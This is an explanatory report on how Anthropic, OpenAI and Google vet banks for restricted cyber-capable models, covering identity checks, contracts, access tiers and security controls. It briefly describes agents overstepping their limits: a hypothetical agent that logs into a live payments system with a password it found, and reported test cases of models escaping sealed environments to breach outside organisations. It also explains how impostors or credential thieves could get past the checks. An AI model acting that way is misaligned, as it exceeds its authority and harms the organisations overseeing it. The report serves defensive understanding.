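# How AI developers vet banks for access to restricted frontier models

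## What restricted models are and why banks are offered them

A restricted model is an AI model, or a version of one that refuses fewer requests, that only customers approved by its developer may use. In 2026 three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, set up programmes of this kind for models that can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Large banks were among the first customers that Anthropic and OpenAI let in.

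In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for taking advantage of that flaw, and a patch is the repair. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. A security engineer typically gives one of these models a body of source code and lets it work as an agent, reading files, running tests and choosing its own next step.

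### Two kinds of restriction

The simpler kind of restriction withholds the whole model from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations the Mythos models for defensive work. Google similarly limits access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, as does OpenAI with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The other kind is a generally available model with some of its safeguards lifted for approved customers. These safeguards are the refusals, filters and blocks that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) began by lifting some of them for the company's Opus and Sonnet models, and OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, does the same for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol.

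How much a bank gains from approval depends on what causes the refusals. Some come from misuse classifiers, automated systems outside the model that flag or block requests and answers that look like abuse. Others come from the model itself, because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from the company's own test, which asks models to do things like chain exploits or get around logins. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of requests in its ordinary form and 2.0 per cent with the classifiers removed for approved users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, complied with 95.0 per cent. The test measures how often a model responds, not whether the response works. The two models are closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, while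 GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. A bank that mainly wants to find and fix its own flaws may therefore lose little by staying with the general model, and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start there.

Anthropic has since made the distinction between the two kinds less clear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes a single model under two names. Anyone can buy Fable, which has the stricter safeguards, but only members of the trusted access programmes get Mythos. The November versions follow the same pattern, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Restricted access is therefore often a setting on an account rather than a separate piece of software. Customers also don't receive a copy of the model. Glasswing partners reached Mythos Preview through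 Anthropic's interface or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The developer can therefore switch access off, but anyone who takes over an approved account also gets its relaxed safeguards.

A developer can also share a model's results without giving direct access to the model. Since August, business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, have been able to run Mythos 5 on their own code. They receive a list of findings with suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) identifies direct access as the highest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The vetting of banks mostly concerns direct access.

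### Why defenders and attackers want the same model

Defenders and attackers do much of the same work, as a flaw that OpenAI found with GPT-5.6-Cyber shows. The flaw was in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could turn into a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could assume that the position was valid and omit the check for it. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory outside the list. OpenAI reported the flaw to Google, which fixed it. Until the report, a criminal would have done the same work: reading the code, noticing the missing check, and building an exploit to confirm that it mattered.

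Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests in April, the company's security team compromised a web browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Outside assessments are a useful check because developers have an interest in making their models sound formidable. The British government wrote to Anthropic on 15 April that Mythos was more capable at cyber offence than any other model its AI Security Institute had assessed, CNA reported. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech on 1 May that firms can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses, but that a malicious user could find and exploit the same ones (quoted in Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

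Attackers are already using AI tools other than restricted models. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in a hack on South Korean banks, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The European Systemic Risk Board has warned that the time between a first exploit and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*.

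A developer can seldom tell from the text of a request who is asking. A bank's security tester and a thief could both plausibly ask a model to "find a way into this server without a password", so a filter strict enough to stop the thief also blocks the tester. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged in June that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. When Anthropic released the model more widely as Fable 5, it blocked dual-use cyber work.

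Developers are therefore interested in the person or company behind the request. In April, OpenAI openly began to focus less on limiting what its models could do and more on verifying who could use them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Banks suit this approach because they run large amounts of old code, and the effects of a successful attack on a big bank would spread well beyond its own customers. Anthropic says it chose its partners for that kind of reach, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Robin Vince, chief executive of BNY, told Axios that the developers also want feedback and real-world testing.

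### How banks came to have access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists one bank, JPMorganChase, among the launch partners, alongside technology firms and the Linux Foundation, and adds that more than 40 other organisations received access. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. Insurance Journal, citing people familiar with the meeting, reported that officials urged the banks to run Mythos against their own systems but did not point to any specific threat. It also reported that four more banks were already testing the model.

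OpenAI moved a week later with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it offered through its access scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names seven banks and the asset manager BlackRock among the organisations that had signed up to support the effort. Signing up is weaker evidence than a chief executive's word that the bank has the model. The evidence for the large US banks, nearly all of it from April, is uneven:

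| Bank | Evidence of access to Anthropic's Mythos | Evidence on OpenAI's cyber programme |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Anthropic named it as a launch partner | OpenAI listed it |
| Goldman Sachs | Chief executive David Solomon confirmed it (CNA) | OpenAI listed it |
| Morgan Stanley | Chief executive Ted Pick confirmed it (CNA) | OpenAI listed it |
| BNY | Chief executive Robin Vince confirmed early access to Anthropic's cyber-capable model | Vince confirmed access; OpenAI listed it |
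| Bank of America | Unnamed sources | OpenAI listed it |
| Citigroup | Unnamed sources | OpenAI listed it |
| US Bank | – | OpenAI listed it |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported Vince's confirmation and counted BNY among a few vetted enterprises with early access. Some banks without early access asked whether JPMorgan had gained an unfair advantage, and one source told Reuters that the banks would probably raise the question with the Treasury.

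Banks outside the United States got access much more slowly. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said on 16 April that British financial institutions would get Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). In July Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed adviser, said in an interview that only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the UK operations of US lenders (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). A US export-control directive had led Anthropic to suspend its newest models for part of June, but that cannot explain the whole delay, because Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was already saying at the end of May that UK banks had not worked out access. OpenAI took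 advantage of the delay by offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine major UK banks, and to financial organisations in the EU, Japan and Canada. Greenberg's *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to UK Banks* names Lloyds and Nationwide among those that gained access.

In continental Europe, senior banking and regulatory sources told Reuters in April that they knew of no European financial institution with Mythos. A bank's silence is weak evidence that it lacks access, since several banks do not discuss the subject. UBS and Standard Chartered, for example, declined to comment when S&P Global asked. The EU's cybersecurity agency also had to wait, gaining access to Mythos 5 only after negotiations, as AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported in September.

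On 2 June Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the new members, so the number of banks cannot be worked out from the total.

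In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the CVP into one programme with three levels of approval. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that existing Glasswing members move to the least restricted level, where Anthropic vets each member together with the US government. Security teams and operators of critical infrastructure can apply for the other two levels. Hindustan Times reported that by November Anthropic was extending Mythos to more firms in the US and abroad. As of late 2026, access is well documented for the biggest US banks, and many others can apply. The names of most institutions that have access remain private.

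An ordinary contract with a developer does not show that a bank has access to a restricted model. For example, Anthropic says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are its customers, and Barclays uses Claude on about 120,000 client emails a day, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work*.

Google came later, and had published no selection criteria when it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September it launched the Fairwind Program for the successor model, with more than 650 partners and with financial networks among its priorities, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Google now publishes checks similar in kind to those of its rivals. According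 to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google will run background checks on applicants and require a separate login for each user, with a second proof of identity that resists phishing. Only internal security teams may use the model, the organisation must track their use, and nobody may share or resell access. The description is still broad. For example, Google will verify an applicant's "security history" but does not specify what kind of history would disqualify a bank.

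### What banks found with Mythos

Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (13 May 2026) gives the fullest account of the banks' results, but it relies almost entirely on unnamed sources. One person with knowledge of the findings said Mythos was uncovering from several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities ranked low to moderate. Banks were patching some flaws in days that they might once have left for weeks, and two sources thought the extra work could force banks to take systems offline more often. Anthropic declined to comment on the findings.

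Banks would normally leave low-ranked flaws until later, but several of the sources said these became urgent because Mythos is expert at chaining them into a high-risk one. In a hypothetical example, an internal web page reveals which version of a program a server runs. That version has a minor bug that exposes an employee's password, and nobody has removed that employee's old rights on a payments server. A reviewer who looked at each flaw separately would rate them all low or moderate, but together they lead from the web page to the payments system.

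The only detailed account from a named source comes from outside banking. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a Glasswing member, told Reuters that his team spent a weekend working out how to use the model before they started looking for bugs. This helps explain why smaller banks struggle. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text by which developers bill). That was five times the price of Anthropic's best public model at the time, although Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for Glasswing partners and other Mythos customers. The sources said the large banks have been passing what they learn to smaller ones.

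Anthropic has given larger totals under its own name, but they cover every industry. CNA reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of some partners. It is not known how many of those were in banks' systems or would ever have let an attacker in.

### What the checks have to prevent

In this hypothetical example, Bank A has 50 security staff and 12 contractors from an outside firm. It already has an account with a developer, through which it uses an ordinary model to answer customers' questions. Bank A now applies for a restricted model, and five things could go wrong.

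Someone could register a web address resembling Bank A's and apply in its name. Developers counter this with Know Your Business (KYB) checks, which establish that a company exists, that it is what it claims to be, and that the developer is allowed to do business with it. They also ask the customer for attestations, which are signed statements that something is true. The developer may or may not test these statements. If an impostor passes these checks, the later controls protect the impostor's account.

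A dishonest insider could also misuse the model. If one of the 62 people asks it for an exploit against a competitor, no identity check will catch the request, because that person has a genuine job and a genuine login. The developer's best chance of noticing is to review the record of what people asked. But the bank's prompts may contain confidential code, so it may ask for zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement in which the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. The developer then has much less to review.

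An outsider with stolen credentials can get in under an honest employee's name. With single sign-on (SSO), staff log in through the bank's own identity system, so when a contractor leaves, Bank A can revoke their access itself. Software usually connects with an API key, a secret string that lets a program call the model and works for whoever holds it unless other controls apply. One such control is IP allowlisting, where the developer accepts requests only from listed network addresses. Unapproved people have already reached a restricted model, in the same month that these programmes began.

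Use beyond the approved scope can happen without criminal intent. The approved scope is the set of people, systems and purposes for which the developer granted access. If the developer relaxes the safeguards on Bank A's whole existing account, the change also applies to the bank's customer service chatbot, and any customer can use the model without those safeguards. A contractor who gets good results at the bank might also run the model on another client's systems without that client's agreement.

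The last danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI states that models with reduced safeguards carry added risk from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its user or developer intended. An agent that Bank A sets to work on a copy of its payments system might find a working password for the live system and log in, even though everyone involved is honest and approved. Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic and other developers have disclosed more serious cases from their own testing, in which models breached outside organisations after reaching the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. According to Khaleej Times, US bank regulators have begun to ask what stops an agent from exceeding its authority and how the bank would shut it down.

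## Verifying the bank, the applicant and the purpose

When Bank A applies for a restricted model, the developer has to find out whether Bank A exists, whether the person applying may act for it, and what the bank wants the model for. A company register shows that Bank A is a real bank, but anyone can copy its name and registration number from there. A passport shows who the applicant is, but not whether Bank A employs him. Neither shows what he will do once he has access, so developers rely mostly on his own description of the work and on a contract that penalizes a false one.

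OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their procedures and changed them several times in 2026. The versions below date from late November and early December.

### How OpenAI checks a company

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two access tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or confirming that a reported vulnerability is real. Daybreak Red is for advanced testing that the system's owner has authorised, and it also gives access to specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is only for organisations.

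Companies now apply inside OpenAI's products, from either their API account or their ChatGPT workspace, and one approval covers both. Any user can start the application, but an administrator of the company's account must approve and submit it. As recently as 21 November, OpenAI was sending companies to a separate request page. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for the staff who coordinate an application, still begins with an intake form, but it remains the fullest description of the later steps.

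The administrator's approval shows that someone with control over the account supports the application. Bank A already has an API account, so requiring this approval prevents a junior analyst from enrolling the whole bank alone. The approval is much less useful for a new account, because whoever opens an account becomes its administrator. An impostor can open one under the name "Bank A Security" and approve his own application.

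OpenAI may ask about the company's security capabilities, the defensive work it intends to do and the account it will use. In August the form also required the submitter to attest that they had authority to sign for the company and had obtained every internal approval, but an impostor could attest to this as easily as an employee.

The next step is the KYB check. Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses, emails the contact named in the form to ask for the company's details. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, which covers business checks across its products, indicates what such a check may involve. The applicant provides the company's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with business registers or tax records, examine the documents and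 screen the company for compliance risks. These include sanctions, since the law forbids business with people and companies on a sanctions list. OpenAI had introduced sanctions screening with Persona's help by spring 2025, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

If Bank A passes, OpenAI knows that the bank exists and that OpenAI may do business with it, but not that the applicant represents the bank. Persona sends its request to an email address that the applicant supplied, so an impostor could supply one at a lookalike domain and answer with Bank A's real name, address and registration number, all of which would match the register. OpenAI's general rules allow it to ask for proof that the person may act for the company, but it does so only in some cases. A developer could check that the applicant represents the bank by calling the bank on a telephone number that the developer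 found independently, for example in a regulator's list of licensed banks. OpenAI's published steps do not mention such a call. Impersonating a very large bank is probably harder, because the bank is likely to have an account manager at OpenAI who knows some of its staff.

The August form also told applicants to expect a check of their government-issued identity document after applying. Under OpenAI's general rules, the document must be the physical original, unexpired and with a clear photograph. The company refuses photocopies, screenshots, digital driving licences and company badges. It may also ask for a selfie, which must match the photograph. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which stops someone from using the same passport for several invented companies. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in 2025, it set a looser limit of one organisation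 per document every 90 days.

It is less clear whether every enterprise applicant still goes through the identity check. The onboarding guide mentions only KYB, and OpenAI wrote in November that enterprises may go through an organisation check instead of an individual one. Where the identity check happens, it ties the application to a person whom the developer could later name to the police, but it can't establish what that person intends.

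OpenAI then carries out what it calls internal eligibility and suitability checks. The factors it names are risk, the intended use, the results of identity and trust verification, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It gives no weights or thresholds for them. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval, and Daybreak is not available in every region.

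Most of the evidence for a bank's purpose comes from the bank itself. A reviewer can at least judge whether the account is plausible, although a well-prepared impostor will also give a plausible one. Bank A, for example, has 50 security staff and says it wants to check its own payments code, which makes sense. A two-person company that registered last month and wants exploits for banking software would need to give a fuller explanation.

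Finally, OpenAI tells the company whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Approval for Blue doesn't imply approval for Red, and a Red customer needs a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The decision also specifies which of Bank A's users and accounts are covered, which models they can use and for what work. An administrator still has to turn on the access.

### What the contract adds

The checks so far describe the bank when it applies, but a contract can cover what happens afterwards. In August 2026 OpenAI required participants to accept an addendum to its normal services agreement. Six of the addendum's provisions serve loosely as checks.

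The most basic check is a warranty, the bank's contractual guarantee that everything on the form is "true and correct in all respects". The employee who submits the form promises only that the answers are accurate to the best of his knowledge after reasonable enquiry. If he makes an honest mistake about how the bank will use the model, the bank may have broken its guarantee even though he kept his promise. That gives the bank a reason to have someone else read the form before it goes out.

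The bank must also report material changes for as long as it uses the programme. If Bank A writes that it will use the model only on its own payments code, and six months later wants to scan the software of a start-up it plans to buy, it would have to tell OpenAI. Failing to do so is a material breach, as is giving false information in the first place.

Another clause limits access to approved use cases, meaning legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by the customer's "own personnel". The addendum does not define "personnel", so Bank A would benefit from settling in writing whether the term covers its 12 contractors, who work in its offices but for another firm.

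A bank may not give third parties its approved credentials, which are the account's identifier, its API keys and the individual user names that OpenAI has accepted. The bank is responsible for everything done with them, even by a former contractor who kept a key. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use.

OpenAI also reserves the right to take any action it considers necessary, including suspending or ending access without a refund. It does not have to prove a breach first, so it can act on suspicion while an attack may still be under way. But a false alarm could leave Bank A's security team without the model in the middle of an investigation.

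The last provision is an indemnity, which requires the bank to reimburse OpenAI, including its reasonable legal fees, if anyone uses the bank's credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party makes OpenAI pay for the harm. The normal agreement limits a customer's liability, but that limit does not apply here. Suppose the limit is $5 million, and a contractor uses Bank A's key to break into another company, which then wins $40 million from OpenAI. Bank A would owe the full $40 million. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause are exempt.

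These terms give a real bank strong reasons to answer carefully and to supervise its staff. They do little against an impostor, who signs the contract in someone else's name and has no intention of paying. The contract therefore depends on the identity checks, because OpenAI can't enforce the terms without knowing who agreed to them.

It is uncertain whether the August terms still apply in full to new applicants. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* has since replaced the August form, and most companies now apply inside the product. OpenAI's *Service terms*, the general conditions updated on 13 November, have no section on Daybreak, so they neither repeat nor cancel the August addendum. OpenAI's current guidance keeps some of the addendum's rules. Customers must still accept the Cyber Abuse Policy and stay within the approved scope, and they may not share or sell access. The guidance does not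 mention the indemnity. A bank that accepted the addendum should assume it still applies unless a later agreement replaced it. New applicants should check whether the terms OpenAI presents to them include the indemnity. A large bank may also have negotiated its own version.

### How Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works

Anthropic asks for similar information but demands more evidence as the level of access rises. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and recommends the lowest of them for most operators of critical infrastructure:

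| Tier | Typical work at a bank | What the bank provides | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Company and applicant details, a description of the work, an attestation about security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on the bank's own systems, developing exploits | The same, plus evidence about its security programme and testing team | Two weeks, currently longer |
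| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as interbank transfer infrastructure | Proof of authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access does not allow | None |

Only an owner or administrator of the bank's account can apply. Anthropic treats each account as a separate organisation, and a company's Claude workspace and its API console count as two, so approval for one does not carry over to the other. The applicant should use an email address at the bank's domain. This is a modest test of whether they work there, and it requires the reviewer to distinguish the bank's real domain from a lookalike.

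Anthropic also uses Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, someone applying on behalf of a company should have its legal name, address and registration number ready, as well as their own physical photo ID and a phone for a live selfie. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can consult the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. A weakness in Persona's checks could therefore affect both developers' programmes.

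The applicant then describes the team's work and attests to a list of security controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Defense Access requires little else. A bank that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must also name the team and its leader, give the team's approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It must provide one piece of evidence that the team does this work, which can be testers' recognised certificates, published research or a redacted internal test report. It must also provide proof of a security programme and, for critical infrastructure, its entry in an official register of its sector.

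Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check at its source, such as a public register or the website of the body that issued a certificate. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence has to match the applicant. Requests for evidence of the bank's purpose also help to expose an impostor, because an internal test report is much harder to obtain than Bank A's registration number, which anyone can look up.

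An applicant who asks for Red Team or Specialized Access but qualifies for a lower tier receives the lower one while the review continues. Anthropic's target for a decision was two business days in July and seven in October. Two days for Defense Access leaves little time for independent research, so Anthropic presumably relies heavily on Persona's result and the applicant's own statements for this tier.

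By default, approval covers only internal use, which means security work on the bank's own code, products and infrastructure. If Bank A's staff also used the model to look for flaws in a smaller bank's systems, that would be external use, and Bank A would need separate approval for a "managed service". In a managed service, the customer receives only work that the provider's staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. The application must name a company officer who signs off on the service, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Anthropic does not currently approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves, such as Bank A's chatbot.

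This distinction matters for the 12 contractors, because Bank A can't simply list them alongside its own testers. Anthropic says that when an organisation relies on outside testers for Red Team work, the testing firm should apply. The firm would have to prove its own credentials, for instance with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm that lacks such credentials must have, among other things, a business registration at least one year old and two certified testers. Because the testing firm would be working for a client, it would also need approval for external use.

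An approval email that one company received in September, before Anthropic introduced the three tiers, shows how narrow the permission can be. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) names a single account and limits the relaxed safeguards to the uses that the company had described. Anthropic could revoke or narrow the approval if it found activity outside those uses. Anthropic can therefore judge an applicant's later use of the model against his own description of his work. A vague description would make it harder to tell when he has gone beyond it.

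### How Anthropic chooses Glasswing members

Anthropic has said only in general terms that it chose Glasswing members for their wide reach and adequate security, so Bank A could not tell whether it would have qualified.

Specialized Access, which Glasswing members have been joining since October, is the tier that Anthropic vets together with the US government. Anthropic does not explain what the government examines, or whether it can veto a bank that Anthropic wants to admit. Existing members don't need new approval for current models. JPMorganChase, for example, keeps its access because Anthropic selected it before the present rules existed. The wording does not rule out a new review when a future model arrives.

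The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons why an organisation might not get access, and these apply to all tiers. Anthropic considers whether the work is defensive and whether it can confirm who the applicant is. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also looks at the applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to hand over access.

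A bank outside the United States might pass every identity check and still be refused because its government could order it to open the account. Anthropic names no countries, but says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad.

### Weaknesses of remote identity checks

In a remote identity check, the reviewer sees only what the applicant's device sends, whereas a bank clerk in a branch can handle the passport and look at the customer. The document could be forged or stolen. A paid stand-in could show his own passport and then hand the account to someone else. Software can also generate or alter a face on video, so a live selfie is weaker evidence than it used to be. The rules against photocopies and screenshots make the simplest of these tricks harder, but they can't stop a stand-in, because everything he presents is real.

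Company checks have a similar limit, because someone with honest-looking papers can register a genuine company and truthfully answer every question about it. Anthropic's one-year minimum for smaller testing firms slows this down, but a criminal can wait a year. OpenAI tells applicants that it does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse, and describes them as working with its other safeguards.

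Verification systems can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. In August OpenAI said that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and asked people to verify again, but didn't promise to restore their access. It did not explain what had gone wrong or how many accounts were involved. The request to verify again suggests that OpenAI had approved some people without a sound check, but it reported no misuse. Because the accounts belonged to individuals, the fault is weak evidence of how well OpenAI checks banks. It does show that an approval that looks valid can rest on a faulty check, and that the customer may have no way of knowing.

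A developer might notice an impostor only when the real bank applies. If a bank applied to OpenAI and an approved account already had the same registration number but a different email domain, that would be an obvious warning sign. Someone would still have to investigate, because large banks have several accounts for legitimate reasons. If the real bank never applied, the developer would have to rely on signs that the account was being misused.

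Checks can also reject honest applicants. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a company reported that an employee had started the process from his own account and the company's authorised representative had then scanned his ID. The face and the document did not match, so the system rejected them. The company said that even the authorised representative could not start again after that. The company was trying to publish an app, not applying for Daybreak, but the same mistake could easily happen at a bank, where an assistant often fills in forms for an executive.

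In another post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, someone said he had completed Persona's check and then failed OpenAI's verification. He asked OpenAI to confirm that its system had recorded the result correctly. Both stories are unverified, and people whom OpenAI had good reason to reject might also complain. But OpenAI's rules make any such mistakes hard to correct. In August it allowed no retries or appeals in Daybreak verification. By November an applicant could try again if the system offered another attempt, but support staff still could not override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

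### False approvals and wrongful refusals

The developers' guides give no error rates, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that 2,000 organisations apply and 10 of them are false. The check catches 90 per cent of the false applicants and wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the honest ones:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False applicants | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Honest applicants | about 1,930 | about 60 | 1,990 |

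The check admits one false applicant and refuses about 60 honest organisations. Although it is fairly accurate, roughly 87 per cent of the applicants it refuses (60 out of 69) are honest, because honest applicants are much more common. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a bank has done anything wrong.

The one false applicant who gets through is only about 0.05 per cent of the approvals, but may do far more harm than the average customer does good. He is also probably the best prepared of the ten, because crude forgeries will mostly fail.

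A stricter check might catch 99 per cent of false applicants but wrongly reject 10 per cent of honest ones. The chance that any of the ten false applicants got in would then fall to about one in ten, but the number of honest organisations refused would rise to 199. Some of these would be banks, which would then look for flaws in their own systems with weaker tools while attackers used whatever they could get.

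If everyone who fails the original check may try once more, and the second result does not depend on the first, the number of honest organisations shut out falls from about 60 to about 2. This is because only 3 per cent of those who fail the first time fail again. But each false applicant's chance of getting in rises from 10 to 19 per cent, so on average about two succeed instead of one.

Real attempts are not independent. If Bank A's entry in the company register is out of date, the bank will keep failing until it corrects the entry. A false applicant may learn from the failure and return with better documents. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and advises them to bring stronger evidence. OpenAI does not disclose its reasons for refusing an applicant, which gives an impostor less to learn from but leaves an honest bank guessing what to fix.

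## Reviewing the bank's security before approval

A criminal who can't get approval in a bank's name can try to break into a bank that already has it, so the developer also has to judge how well the bank would protect its access.

How much a thief gains from a stolen login depends on the tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations, attempting ten challenges five times each at each access level tested. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. A stolen Red Team login would therefore help a thief much more with attacks of this kind than a stolen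 Defense login, which would help fairly little. This is a good reason to ask more of banks at the higher tier.

### What the developer needs to know

Administrators matter most because they can add users and switch on the relaxed safeguards. At Bank A, the team behind the customer service chatbot opened the existing API account, so its administrators may be web developers who have never handled an exploit. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25, and counts every administrator towards the limit, which gives a bank some reason to have few of them.

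The developer also needs to know how staff log in. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but some kinds are easy to defeat. For example, a fake login page can collect both the password and a six-digit code, and an attacker can use them within seconds. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a hardware security key, works only with the real site's address, so the fake page collects nothing useful.

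With single sign-on, the strength of the login depends on the bank's own system. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes a setting with stricter sign-in rules, but it is available only for personal accounts, not for accounts that a company manages. OpenAI said it would require hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts, according to SecurityBrief UK. The login rule for independent researchers is therefore more specific than the one OpenAI's onboarding guide sets for banks.

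The model's output also needs protection, because a thief with a list of Bank A's unpatched flaws doesn't need the model. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos models for at least 30 days by default. The bank will have its own copies on testers' laptops, in email and in the system where it tracks repairs. Some findings will also leave the bank. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that members may now pass them to other security teams, regulators, software maintainers and the press, under the usual norms of responsible disclosure. Sharing helps others fix the same flaws, but someone at the bank has to decide what to share and when.

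The developer needs to know who employs Bank A's contractors, whose computers they use and which other clients they serve. It also needs to know how the bank would discover a leak, who could cut off access at any hour, and who would call the developer.

### Published and unpublished requirements

Anthropic asks applicants to attest to these controls:

| Tier | Controls |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | MFA of any kind, and API keys replaced at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant MFA and no long-lived API keys |
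| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant MFA, API keys replaced at least every seven days, accounts on the company's own email domain, devices that the organisation controls, controls on outbound network traffic, and background checks |
| Specialized Access | Everything for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

If a bank replaces its keys weekly, a stolen key works for seven days at most. From December, Anthropic wants banks to use the method described in its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*. The bank's software proves its identity through a system the bank already uses, such as its cloud provider's, and receives a short-lived credential when it makes a request. This leaves no permanent key to steal, although an attacker who controls the bank's server could still request credentials.

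Anthropic's instructions for the two upper tiers are inconsistent. The list of controls allows API keys if the bank replaces them weekly, but the set-up steps require the bank to turn keys off. Banks should plan for the stricter requirement, because Anthropic's Console, the site where customers manage API access, keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply.

The list is fairly specific about logins, devices and staff but does not cover where the bank stores the model's output or how soon the bank must report a leak. For details, Anthropic refers applicants to a separate article on the programme's security requirements, which a bank should read before signing anything.

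OpenAI requires single sign-on wherever a company uses Daybreak Red. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also requires IP allowlisting by default when software connects through the API, so a stolen key won't work from most places outside the bank's network. Anthropic offers allowlisting on its Enterprise plan, according to its *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* (2026), but does not list it among the controls for any tier.

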